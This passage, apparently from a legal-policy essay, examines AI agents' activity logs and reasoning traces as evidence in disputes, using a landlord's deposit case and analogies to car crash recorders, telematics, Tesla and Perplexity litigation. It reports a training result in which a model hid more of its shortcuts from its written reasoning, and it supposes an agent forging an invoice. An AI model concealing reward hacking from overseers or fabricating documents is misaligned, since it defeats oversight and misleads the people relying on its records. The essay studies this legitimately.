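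That crash happened before the EU's design became compulsory, so it can't show that the design has failed. But there is also no good sign that the design has kept recorders out of disputes. The law firm Jones Day's *Black Boxes in Automobiles* (2021) said the limits on use should calm fears about privacy, but that the rules left several questions open about recording drivers' wrongful behaviour. In Belgium, the Vias institute's *Uitlezen van EDR bij verkeersongevallen* studies how investigators read recorders after crashes and whether the data adds to what the police find, including on speeding and inattention. In Britain, where courts are outside the EU system, TRL's *Event Data Recorders* (2025) expects injury lawyers' access to recorder data to keep growing.

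An anonymised agent log would have the same problem. It would be worth removing the landlord's name before the provider gave the log to a safety researcher. But the tenant would ask for the log of the agent that wrote to him on a particular day, and he would already know whose agent it was.

### When the company holds the record

A crash recorder keeps its data in the car, so other people can get it only if someone has access to the car, while telematics data goes straight to a company's servers. The Driver Privacy Act covers data from crash recorders, so it generally doesn't give a driver ownership of the other data her car transmits. Litigants can subpoena that data from a carmaker or an insurer. Insurers that offer discounts for careful driving collect similar records through phone apps or plug-in devices, and the company that holds a driver's records may also decide whether to pay her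 claim.

Police have had easy access to some of this data. In 2014 the car industry promised in a set of privacy principles that it would generally require a warrant or court order before giving the government a driver's location. When Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey asked manufacturers about their practices ten years later, eight, including Toyota, Volkswagen and BMW, said they would hand over location data in response to a subpoena, which doesn't need a judge's approval. Only Tesla said it told customers about such demands. Drivers had relied on a promise that companies could abandon without telling them, though *Chatrie* has since made it much harder for police to defend getting location records with a subpoena.

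Commercial use of the data was a more immediate problem for most drivers. In March 2024 the *New York Times* described a man near Seattle whose insurance premium had risen by 21%. He asked the data broker LexisNexis for his file and found details of 640 trips that he or his wife had made in their leased Chevrolet over six months, including every instance of speeding, hard braking and rapid acceleration. The data had come from General Motors (GM), which made the car.

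In January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accused General Motors (GM) of collecting and selling drivers' data without their informed consent. It alleged that GM had recorded some drivers' precise location as often as every three seconds. Many of them had signed up for a feature called Smart Driver, which GM presented as a way to assess their own driving.

The FTC finalized its order against GM in January 2026. For five years, GM may not give location or driving-behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies, the companies that compile files for insurers and lenders. For the order's full 20 years, GM must generally get drivers' express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from their cars. It must also let drivers obtain and delete their data and, where the car allows it, turn off the collection of precise location.

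This is roughly what the loyalty view would ask of an agent's provider. The Smart Driver users resemble someone who asks an agent for help and later finds that the company has passed the agent's notes to her insurer. An order like this could stop companies from selling such records, and it should reduce the data a court could demand. But GM must still answer a valid subpoena or warrant for whatever it keeps.

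### The file Tesla could not find

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs needed a record that Tesla held and had trouble getting it. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing next to the parked vehicle, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

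Angulo and Benavides's family sued Tesla. They wanted the data the car had saved about the crash, including what its sensors had detected, but for years Tesla said it didn't have it. According to the *Washington Post*, they eventually hired a hacker who specialised in Tesla's computers. In a copy of the car's storage, he found traces showing that the car had sent a file to Tesla within minutes of the crash and then deleted its local copy. Tesla then found the file on its servers. Its lawyers said the company had handled the matter clumsily but had not tried to hide anything.

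In August 2025 a federal jury put a third of the blame on Tesla and the rest on McGee. Tesla's share of the compensation plus $200 million in punitive damages came to about $243 million. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. The jury also heard other evidence, so nobody can say how the case would have ended without the file.

McGee had admitted that he took his eyes off the road. A record of only his speed and braking might have made him look solely to blame, but the fuller record let the jury examine the software too. The landlord would be in a similar position if she asked for a fair calculation and her agent misread the date. Her best evidence against the provider might then be a reasoning trace that only the provider holds, and the provider would have little incentive to look hard for it.

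Legal ownership of the trace wouldn't solve this problem by itself, because a right to a file is of little use while the company says the file doesn't exist. A copy on the user's own device would be more useful, as would a hash of each entry, which she could use to prove that the provider had once held that entry. The deletion in McGee's car shows the risk, since it left the only complete copy with the company that had the most to lose from it.

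Engineers have also designed a record for disputes over whether a person or a machine was in control. Its time-stamped flags show when an automated system was driving and when a human was. A group from the engineering association IEEE asked NHTSA to adopt its standard for such records, which would also lock crash data with digital keys so that only the owner and people with a legal exception could read it. NHTSA declined in its May 2026 rule, saying the request was outside the rule's scope. An agent's log would need similar flags to show which steps the user ordered or approved and which the software chose.

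### Speed and purpose

| | Crash recorder | Telematics | Agent's activity log |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it holds | Speed, braking, accelerator, seat belt | Trips, driving habits, often location | Instructions, searches, reasoning, actions |
| How much survives | Seconds around a crash | Often months of ordinary driving | Days to years, depending on the provider |
| Who holds it | Whoever has the car | Carmaker or insurer | Usually the provider |
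| What a bystander could have seen | Most of it | Single trips, but rarely the whole pattern | Only actions that reach other people |

Drivers have had more protection from how little the recorder keeps than from owning its data. No court can order Diaz to produce her speed on the drive to work the week before the crash, because the recorder overwrote it. Telematics customers have no such protection. But regulators and manufacturers can make recorders keep more. American recorders are going from 5 seconds of data to 20, and by EUDARTS Group's count, the European rules have added 23 items to an initial 41.

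Giving an agent the same kind of memory would be hard. A sensor can detect the jolt of a crash, so the car's computer can immediately identify which seconds to save. An agent that misreads the date on a repair quote produces no such signal. The landlord and the tenant might not notice for weeks, and by then a log that overwrote itself every few minutes would be useless to both of them. Cockpit recorders have less of this problem because a plane crash is as obvious as a car crash.

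The contents differ even more. Mobley's recorder showed how fast he was driving, but not why. His speed was enough to support the charges, and most crash cases depend mainly on how someone drove. The tenant's claim to a penalty depends on the landlord's purpose, which the landlord stated in her instruction. The ownership and warrant rules that could expose a few numbers about a driver would also expose that statement, which might decide the case.

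Some judges have refused to protect car recorders, but much of their reasoning would support requiring the police to get a warrant for the landlord's log. The trial judge in *Diaz* stressed that nobody can record a communication on these devices and that the driver doesn't control them. The dissenting judge in *Worsham* would have admitted the data because the driver hadn't created it, hadn't put a password on it and probably didn't know it existed. He contrasted it with the contents of a phone, which its owner mostly creates and locks. The landlord wrote her instruction herself, in an account that presumably has a password.

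The tenant wouldn't need to cite the car cases, because the Fourth Amendment doesn't limit what a private opponent can ask for in discovery. For the same reason, those cases offer the landlord very little help against him.

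## Whether an agent's log helps or hurts its user

If the landlord had asked her agent for a fair calculation, the log would prove her good faith instead of her bad faith. Whether she needs that proof depends partly on whether the law attributes the agent's act to her or to someone else. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, became the first American appeals court to answer part of that question, in a case about shopping.

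### Who enters the shop

Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional agent, the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon for the user. Amazon didn't want the agent on its site. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian statute. The federal Act covers "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation.

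Judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon in March 2026. She thought a shopper's permission did not entitle Perplexity's agent to use the shopper's account if Amazon refused. Her injunction barred the agent from Amazon's systems and ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had collected, including customers' data. The order would probably have covered screenshots of the agent's actions in shoppers' accounts, which some shoppers might later have needed as evidence. It never took effect because the courts suspended it during the appeal (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

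The appeal depended on how the Assistant works. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The user tells the Assistant what she wants.
2. Her browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The Assistant sends screenshots of the page and her instructions to Perplexity's servers.
4. Those servers send back directions, and the Assistant carries them out in her browser.

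Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. On 4 August, the panel held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and that it is the user who accesses Amazon's computers, with the tool's help. The panel unanimously rejected the view, which Stockopedia quotes Judge Eric Tung suggesting at the June hearing, that the user gives Perplexity the key and Perplexity goes in.

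The panel also worried that if Perplexity were trespassing, the shoppers who helped it get in might be committing a crime too. Courts read ambiguous criminal statutes in favour of the accused. The ruling that the user was the one acting therefore also protected users from one kind of liability.

The judges kept the ruling narrow, writing that "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They decided only that, on a preliminary record, Amazon was unlikely to win under two hacking statutes. They left open claims in tort, the law of civil wrongs, and a footnote preserves Amazon's power to set terms of service for its users. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) adds that the result could differ for an agent with more autonomy,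 or one whose provider communicates directly with the website.

The landlord's agent runs in the cloud, so its provider's servers contact her email host without going through her computer. A court could follow the Ninth Circuit's reasoning and still find that the agent's provider, not she, accessed the mailbox.

Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August, arguing that the panel had failed to defer to Chesney's factual findings and had refused to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision (MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court. It now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).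 The ruling depends on a description of which computers contact which, so records of that traffic could undo it.

### Disputes with users

The day after the ruling, Mike Masnick of Techdirt drew the uncomfortable conclusion that the toolmaker escapes liability and the risk passes to whoever sent the tool. HaystackID, which reports his comment, expects such disputes to proceed user by user, depending on what each person told their agent and what the agent then did. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had supported Perplexity's side in court, called the decision "a win for user control". Masnick and the Institute can both be right, since control over an agent is a good reason to hold someone responsible for it.

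There are some signs that Masnick's prediction is coming true. In September Amazon blocked Muse, an assistant made by Meta, and showed Muse's users a pop-up warning that access by an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". Contract claims can also be expensive for the defendant. According to Ropes & Gray, LinkedIn lost a hacking claim against the data company hiQ but later obtained a $500,000 judgment after a court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. But hiQ was a business that copied data on a large scale. Amazon's September complaint was still against Perplexity rather than a shopper, and blocking an agent or closing an account costs far less than suing a shopper.

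If Amazon did pursue her, the log could help or hurt her, depending on the instruction it recorded. "Order cat litter from Amazon" would show that she sent an agent where the terms forbade it, even if she did so innocently, while "Find me the cheapest cat litter" would show that the software chose the shop.

A landlord is probably responsible for a false claim that her agent sends to a tenant, at least for returning the money, though the Ninth Circuit didn't decide this. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, lets automated programs form contracts for the people who use them, and its official commentary calls such a program their tool. But being responsible for the result doesn't prove that she acted in bad faith. To decide that, a court needs to know what she asked the agent to do.

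### Four versions of the deposit case

The landlord's instruction may have been proper or improper, and the agent may have followed it or departed from it.

| Instruction | What the agent did | Main effect of the log |
|---|---|---|
| Proper: "Work out a fair deduction" | Followed it and used a genuine invoice for damage | Supports her claim, though the invoice does most of the work |
| Proper: "Work out a fair deduction" | Departed from it by misreading the date on the old quote | Clears her of bad faith and points to the provider |
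| Improper: "Find grounds to keep the deposit" | Followed it and used the old quote as a pretext | Proves the tenant's case for a penalty |
| Improper: "Find grounds to keep the deposit" | Departed from it by sending an honest calculation, or by forging an invoice | Shows what she wanted, but also what she didn't ask for |

When everything goes well, the log matters little. In California, a landlord has to prove that her deductions from a security deposit were reasonable. A record of how the agent reached the figure would help her, but she could also prove it with the invoice and some photographs.

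A landlord gains most from the log when she asked her agent for something fair and it made a mistake. Without the log, no one could tell her apart from a landlord who wanted a pretext. The log would also support a complaint to the agent's provider, though the terms of service probably limit what she can recover. *Benavides v. Tesla* shows the value of recording what the software did as well as what the person did.

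Later entries might spoil that defence. Suppose the agent sent her a summary the next morning that gave the date of the quote, and the log shows that she opened it and left the claim uncorrected for three weeks. The log would then prove when an honest mistake became a knowing one.

If the landlord wanted a pretext and the agent gave her one, the log favours the tenant. But the instruction "find grounds to keep the deposit" does not settle what she wanted, because a landlord who had just seen a ruined floor might type the same thing, meaning that the agent should find the paperwork. To read the instruction fairly, someone would need to see the entries around it, such as photographs she uploaded or a first answer she rejected. She would have trouble blaming the provider when the agent did what she asked, although the tenant might argue that a well-designed agent should have refused.

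An agent that ignores a landlord's improper instruction may act better or worse than she asked. If it sends the tenant an honest calculation, the tenant loses nothing and has no reason to sue. The landlord's instruction remains in the log, though, and another tenant's lawyer might later offer it as evidence of how she treats deposits. If the agent instead forges an invoice, the log shows that she wanted to keep money she wasn't owed but never asked for a forgery. That distinction could matter much more to a prosecutor than to the tenant.

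Honest users of unreliable agents have the most to gain from logs. As agents make fewer mistakes, a larger share of disputes will come from what users asked for, so logs will clear a smaller share of the users involved.

### When keeping quiet looks like guilt

A log can still hurt the user under a compromise that lets her decide when to show it. Others know she would show it if it cleared her, so when she keeps it closed, they can infer that it doesn't.

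The law professor Scott Peppet described this problem in *Unraveling Privacy* (2011), applying an older result from economics to personal data. People with good records reveal them to get better treatment. Others must then reveal theirs or be suspected of hiding something bad, so disclosure is no longer a free choice. For example, careful drivers accept car insurers' monitoring devices for the discount, and drivers who refuse begin to look careless.

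Suppose 100 landlords have each sent a tenant a false claim, and each has an agent's log that only that landlord can open. Forty of the logs contain a plainly fair instruction, thirty an ambiguous one and thirty a demand for a pretext. A judge who knows these proportions but hasn't seen the logs would put the chance that any one landlord wanted a pretext at 30%. The forty with fair instructions then show their logs. Half of the remaining sixty wanted a pretext, so the judge now puts the chance for each of them at 50%. A landlord with an ambiguous log would now probably do better to show it. Once all thirty of those landlords have done so, the judge can be certain that the last thirty wanted a pretext, even though nobody has ordered any landlord to disclose a log.

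In practice the process often stops partway. It can finish only if the audience knows the log exists and can check that it is genuine and complete, and if the user loses little by showing it. Many people don't know what their agent stores, and a user who shows a log full of medical searches and family emails gives up a lot of privacy.

Some of the technology meant to protect users weakens these limits. With a Merkle proof, the landlord can prove that an instruction is genuine without revealing the rest of the log. That makes honest disclosure easy, so silence becomes harder to excuse. A log under the user's own key is the most exposed to unravelling, because opening it is plainly her choice.

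### What a court may infer

Unravelling depends on suspicion of whatever is withheld, and courts sometimes forbid acting on that suspicion. In California, when someone validly claims a privilege, the judge and jury may not infer anything from the claim, and the other side's lawyer may not comment on it. The rule covers the privilege against self-incrimination even in civil cases, so on this point California is stricter than the federal civil courts. If the landlord had asked the agent to organise her emails for her lawyer, and a judge accepted that the exchange was privileged, the tenant couldn't argue that the exchange must contain something bad.

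Her original instruction has no such protection. For ordinary evidence, California's Evidence Code directs courts to be distrustful when a party offers weak evidence but could have produced stronger. A landlord who testifies that she wanted a fair calculation, but doesn't produce the log on her phone, invites that distrust. German courts can go further. If a party disobeys an order to produce a document, the court may accept the opponent's account of its contents.

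Unravelling, where people disclose their logs because withholding them looks suspicious, adds little in a case with full discovery, because a tenant can demand the relevant entries from his landlord's log anyway. It matters most where he can't compel her to produce them, as in most small-claims courts, where a judge can still ask her whether she kept a log. Outside court, rules of evidence don't restrain an insurer, employer or letting platform that asks to see one.

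If a law barred the tenant from using the log but let the landlord offer it, the landlord's silence would again be informative, unless the law also barred any inference from it. Preventing her from offering the log would stop the unravelling, but would also take away her best defence when the agent made the mistake. The better rule is probably to let her offer it, give the tenant the surrounding entries if she does, and forbid any inference if she doesn't. That would work in court, but elsewhere legislators would need to forbid people to ask for logs, as US law already forbids employers to ask for workers' genetic information.

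Routine deletion gives everyone an innocent explanation for having no log. The protection is imperfect because a landlord who knows her instruction was fair can export the log as soon as the tenant complains, which makes a landlord who doesn't export hers look worse. But once a claim has gone undisputed for thirty days, nobody can infer much from a missing log.

### Getting the log into evidence

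A log also has to qualify as evidence. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, which many states follow closely, whoever offers it must give the court enough reason to find that it is what they say it is. The tenant can usually do this by showing that the landlord produced the log from her own account. The landlord has a harder time with a log that favours her, since she could have edited a screenshot. She could ask the provider to certify that its system produces accurate records, or use a certified hash comparison to prove that her copy matches the original. Since 2017, the federal rules have accepted both kinds of certification without a witness, unless the other side raises a good objection.

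The rule against hearsay generally excludes statements that people made outside court if a party offers them to prove that what they said is true. It would exclude little of this log:

- **The instruction.** The tenant can use the landlord's own words against her, because the rule exempts an opponent's statements. If she offers them herself to show that she meant well, an exception for statements of present intention will often cover them.
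- **Tool calls and times.** American courts mostly hold that a machine's automatic output isn't hearsay, because no person made the statement. California's Supreme Court took that view of red-light cameras in 2014.
- **The repair quote.** A contractor wrote it, so the quote may need its own exception if someone relies on it to prove what the repairs cost.
- **The reasoning trace.** No person wrote it, so the hearsay rule may not apply at all, even though much of it reads like testimony.

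It is odd to treat the trace differently from hearsay. Courts distrust hearsay because nobody can cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine the model either. If the trace contains "the user wants an excuse to keep the money", a jury could mistake the model's guess for a witness's account of the landlord's motives. A judge can exclude such a passage if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence, and often should when the passage is a guess about someone's purpose.

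In August 2025 the federal courts' rule-makers published a draft Rule 707 that would deal with part of this problem. It would apply when a party offers a machine's output without an expert witness, and the output would count as expert opinion if a person had given it. The party would have to meet the same reliability standard as for an expert, by showing that the output rests on enough data and on reliable methods reliably applied to the case. The draft exempts simple scientific instruments. Comments closed in February 2026. The draft has no legal force and, under the usual timetable, could not take effect before December 2027.

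Even if Rule 707 became law, it would not cover most of the log, because a record that the agent sent an email at 11.52 p.m. is not an expert opinion. The rule could apply if the agent had estimated the cost of repairs from photographs of the floor and the landlord offered that estimate as evidence. It could also apply if a second AI system read three years of logs and its report that she habitually invented damage was offered as evidence. Such summaries may be more dangerous to users than the logs themselves, because lawyers will be tempted to have software read long logs.

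### What a reasoning trace proves

A trace that gets past these rules may still be an unreliable account of why the agent acted, as in AISI's tests. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) shows how training can make traces less reliable. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, which could have looked like an improvement, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

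An omission from a trace is therefore weak evidence. If the landlord's trace doesn't mention that the quote is older than the tenancy, the agent may have missed the date, or it may have noticed and used the quote anyway. The trace alone wouldn't be enough for her to show an innocent error, or for the provider to show that the agent worked properly. A provider worried about lawsuits could even do deliberately what Google did by accident, and produce traces that would look good in court.

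An explicit statement in the trace is stronger evidence. If the trace contains a statement that the quote predates the tenancy, and the next step uses the quote as proof of damage, the model at least had the date in its context when it wrote the claim. This doesn't prove why it went ahead. Engineers could test that by running the same version again with a different instruction and counting how often it picks the old quote. If it picks the quote just as often when told to "work out a fair deduction", the software is probably at fault. Such a test needs the exact version, its settings and the material it retrieved, and usually only the provider has all of these.

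### Who can get the helpful entries

The landlord can be responsible for what her agent did without being able to see how it did it. Her provider can read all five entries, but she may be able to export only her instruction, the message and a short summary of the trace. The Comet case is similar because the Ninth Circuit treated the user as the one who acts, while the screenshots and directions that explain each step pass through Perplexity's servers.

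This makes the log more dangerous to her than its contents alone would. The entry most likely to hurt her is the one she can certainly retrieve, so the tenant can demand it from her under any of the Rule 34 tests. The entries most likely to help her, the search results and the full trace, may be held by a company that doesn't want her to have them. She can request them through ordinary discovery if she sues the company, but if the tenant sues her and the company isn't a party, she has to subpoena it.

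The landlord's position is still better than the tenant's. Even if the Stored Communications Act covers the provider, it allows disclosure with her consent. In a 2014 dispute over a Gmail account, a California appeals court held that a provider can't use the Act to refuse a valid subpoena once the account holder has expressly consented. The provider could still object that the trace contains trade secrets, and a landlord arguing over a $2,000 deposit may not be able to afford to litigate that objection.

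The European Union has partly corrected this imbalance for some kinds of harm. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes the product was defective if the manufacturer does not comply. The Directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, such as family photographs that an agent wiped. It does not cover purely financial loss, so a landlord in Germany who had to pay a penalty because an agent misread a date could not use this rule.

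## Whether people behave differently when the record can be used against them

So far, the landlord has typed "find grounds to keep the deposit" without thinking about who might read it later. If she knew that her tenant could read it, she might decide not to look for a pretext, as supporters of full logs hope. She might instead withhold information the agent needs, as supporters of the loyalty view predict, or use a tool that keeps no record. There is evidence for all three reactions, but most of it comes from people reading encyclopedia articles, driving company vehicles or working in banks, rather than people using AI agents.

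### Reading and searching after June 2013

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents Edward Snowden had leaked about PRISM, a programme through which the US National Security Agency obtained data from Google, Microsoft and other companies. The surveillance had been running for years, but the public learned of it within days, so researchers could compare what people did before and after the news.

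Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects, such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, from a list of terrorism keywords that the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. The articles drew 81 million views over 32 months. Penney fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after the disclosures and found a sudden drop between them of about 850,000 views a month, or almost 30%. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary from the institute where Penney was a fellow, adds that traffic fell more for topics that survey respondents considered especially private.

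Penney had no control group, because the news reached everyone. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) points out that he counted only desktop views at a time when readers were moving to phones. That gradual move should change the slope of the trend rather than cause a sudden drop in one month, so it probably doesn't explain the whole drop, but it makes the size uncertain. Wars in Gaza also distorted the figures. The article on Hamas drew 1.2 million views in July 2014, compared with about 72,000 in an ordinary month. Whether the analysis shows that the disclosures changed the long-term trend depends on how it treats that one article, so the evidence is stronger for an immediate drop than for a lasting one.

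The effect on web searches is smaller. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2015) tracked 282 search terms in the United States and ten other countries during 2013. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term for how likely it was to get the searcher into trouble. Searches for terms rated likely to cause trouble with the government fell by roughly 10%. Outside the United States, people also searched less for terms that might embarrass them in front of a friend. Google publishes only an index from 0 to 100, so nobody can convert these falls into numbers of searches. In *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker says an earlier version of the analysis found a fall of about 5% in the United States. She had expected no effect, while Marthews, who ran an advocacy group, had thought there might be one.

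Both studies suggest that some people avoid lawful subjects when they think someone is watching. It is harder to say how much people would hold back from an agent. Wikipedia's readers feared an intelligence agency that would almost certainly never notice them. The landlord has a specific opponent with a reason to read her words. That could frighten her more, but only if she expects a dispute when she types them.

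### What people tell a machine that remembers

*Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 827 Swiss internet users. Every three days for six weeks, participants read a news article on a sensitive subject, in a version randomly assigned to mention data tracking or not. For example, one group might read about an American abortion ban, and the other about women deleting period-tracking apps because of the ban.

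Participants were less forthcoming after reading about tracking. Their comfort with sharing an opinion online fell by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. The odds that they felt comfortable searching for information on the subject fell by 13%, and the odds that they would disclose something personal fell by 23%. But participants who happened to receive more tracking articles over the six weeks were not reliably less comfortable overall, so the reaction may fade quickly. The articles barely changed how closely people felt watched, moving the average from 3.69 to 3.77 out of 5. A notice that a court could read their messages might have a larger effect. However, Festic and colleagues describe an Austrian experiment with 500 students in which teaching people about data collection did not significantly change their behaviour.

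A chatbot experiment also found a difference in comfort but no clear difference in behavior. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) had 127 Americans talk to a chatbot about loneliness in one session and hobbies in another. Half talked to a "friendly stranger" that promised to forget them, and half to a companion that promised to remember. The researchers logged all the chats, including those with the stranger. When discussing loneliness, people felt more comfortable with the stranger (5.98 against 5.54 on a seven-point scale), but only if loneliness was the topic of the first session. They also wrote more to the stranger (86 words against 73), but that difference could easily be chance, and the two groups rated themselves equally honest. The chats lasted only about four minutes, and the chatbots differed in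 personality as well as memory.

Neither experiment told people that an opponent in a lawsuit could read what they wrote. Surveys suggest that many users don't know this. In DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026), a survey of nearly 2,000 American adults, only 25% knew that law enforcement can subpoena chats, and 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from people they trust. Kolmogorov's *The ChatGPT subpoena revolution* describes a law firm's October 2025 survey of 1,000 AI users, in which half were unaware of the risk and about half said they would be much more likely to consult a human lawyer if they knew their chats could be subpoenaed. DuckDuckGo sells private AI chat and the law firm sells legal advice, so both benefit from alarming results. People also overstate what they would do in hypothetical cases, particularly when it costs hundreds of dollars an hour,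 as hiring a lawyer does.

If these surveys are even roughly right, people's willingness to confide in chatbots today is little evidence of what they would do under a well-publicised rule, which weakens Robbins's point that people already confide without a privilege. Users may also be learning that their chats can be used against them. beSpacific's *Major law firms are warning clients* (2026) reproduces a Reuters report that American lawyers began to caution clients more urgently after the *Heppner* ruling.

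Some users would lose help they need if they stayed silent. *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, from the British law reform charity JUSTICE, describes someone who asked a chatbot for a phone script after a bailiff contacted them about council tax on a property they had left months earlier. A person who is too worried about subpoenas to explain the situation will get a worse script, and may have no lawyer to ask instead.

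### Drivers who know they are recorded

The evidence that people behave better when recorded comes mainly from vehicles. In *Traffic accident reduction by monitoring driver behaviour with in-car data recorders*, Wouters and Bos (2000) studied seven fleets that used recorders and matched each with at least one similar fleet that didn't. The study covered 840 vehicles, of which 270 had recorders, and 1,836 accidents over about 3,100 vehicle-years. They estimated that the recorders reduced accidents by about 20%.

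The fleets were matched, not randomly chosen, and the reduction varied with the type of transport and the fleet's earlier safety record. A fleet that installs recorders after an unusually bad year will probably improve anyway. *Black box study shows a reduction in the number of accidents*, a summary of the trial, notes that only one fleet could supply figures for the cost of its accident damage, so the trial provides little evidence on whether the accidents also became less serious.

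Fleet managers use the data they record for feedback sessions, training and bonuses, according to the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2019). Bell and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of feedback by putting monitoring systems in 315 commercial vehicles in the United States for about two years. Drivers who saw only a warning light after a harsh manoeuvre did not improve significantly more than a control group, while drivers who also watched the recordings with a supervisor did. Recording seems to change behaviour mainly when drivers expect someone to discuss the recording with them.

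Insurers offer a closer parallel to a court, because they use the record to decide what a driver pays. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studied a large American insurer that offered possible discounts to drivers who accepted temporary monitoring. Volunteers were already safer than average, and became about 30% safer while monitored. The estimate applies only to volunteers, who could expect to gain from being watched. In a Dutch field experiment, Bolderdijk and colleagues (2011) found that young drivers sped less when their premiums depended on it, but didn't drive fewer miles, which was harder to change.

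The finding that consequences matter more than recording probably applies to agents too, which favours giving courts access to logs over leaving them unread on a server. The 20% and 30% figures don't carry over, because a driver controls the car from moment to moment and learns at once when she brakes too hard, while the landlord controls only the instruction, the settings and perhaps an approval. Fear of a lawsuit might stop the landlord from asking for a pretext, or make her check the claim before it goes out, but it can't make the agent read dates correctly. An agent's user may also have to reveal an awkward fact to get good help, while a driver has nothing similar to disclose. Aviation regulators offer immunity for reports of honest mistakes because they expect that people who fear punishment won't report them.

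### Moving the conversation elsewhere

American financial firms must keep their employees' business messages. Many employees, including senior ones, sent such messages through WhatsApp or personal texts, which their firms did not keep. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has fined firms for this since December 2021, starting with the bank JPMorgan. By late 2024, it had charged more than 100 firms and imposed over $2 billion in penalties.

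These cases show that people still use unrecorded channels despite a recording duty, even in a heavily supervised industry. They don't show how often people did so to hide something, since a banker may have used WhatsApp just because the client did. The fines also cover only the firms that regulators caught, and there is no comparison group of banks without a recording duty.

The motive was clearer at Google. Its internal chat system deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless an employee switched history on, and Google left that choice to employees even when they had a duty to preserve evidence. In March 2023 Judge James Donato, who was hearing Epic Games's antitrust case against Google, found that the company had meant to keep the chats from its opponents. He later told the jury it could infer that the missing messages would have hurt Google, and the jury found for Epic. In a separate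 antitrust case, Judge Amit Mehta declined to impose sanctions but criticised Google for training staff to avoid certain words and copy lawyers into sensitive emails.

Users who know that a log can be used against them may hide their intent instead of behaving better. A landlord who knows that a judge may read her log can type "work out a fair deduction" and attach only the old repair quote. The agent will probably produce the same false claim, and the log will now support her. Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon describes a similar result in training. After a penalty accidentally covered the model's written reasoning, the model discussed fewer shortcuts openly but took a larger share of them without mentioning them. If users learn to write for a judge, logs will look cleaner without any improvement in conduct, and the tenant will have worse evidence than he has today.

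Most ordinary users didn't change tools after the Snowden disclosures. In a survey by Pew Research Center (2015), 17% of the Americans who had heard of the surveillance said they had changed how they used search engines at least somewhat. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track people, gained users, but Marthews and Tucker note that by the end of 2013 it still had only 0.4% of Google's traffic. They also report that daily users of the anonymity network Tor rose from under one million to over five million before settling at two to three million. That surge is poor evidence of public concern, because security researchers traced much of it to infected computers using Tor without their owners' knowledge.

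For agents, the equivalent is to run an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on a personal computer with logging switched off. No provider would then have a log to hand over or investigate. This takes more effort than opening WhatsApp, so fewer people will do it, but those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to try. There seem to be no published figures on how many people choose such tools to avoid legal exposure. Download counts wouldn't show this, since people also run their own models to save money or work offline. Providers could get some evidence by checking whether temporary chats became more common after *Heppner*, especially for legal questions.

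### An experiment with real money

A direct test would offer the same agent to randomly assigned groups of people under different, clearly stated logging rules. A provider can't honestly run every version of this test, because it can't promise that a real court will ignore a log. Researchers could avoid that problem by using a mock court and setting its rules themselves.

In such an experiment, participants would play landlords and tenants for real money. Each landlord would get an agent and a mailbox containing a $10 invoice for genuine damage and an older $50 quote. Both players would agree in advance to let an adjudicator settle any dispute. The landlord would read one of four rules before starting.

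| Group | What happens to the log | What the adjudicator may see |
|---|---|---|
| Open log | The researchers keep it | Any relevant entry the tenant asks for |
| No log | The software deletes it when the task ends | Nothing |
| Restricted log | The researchers keep it to study faults | An entry only if the tenant can't prove his case without it |
| User's key | The landlord keeps it encrypted | Whatever she chooses to show or the adjudicator orders her to open |

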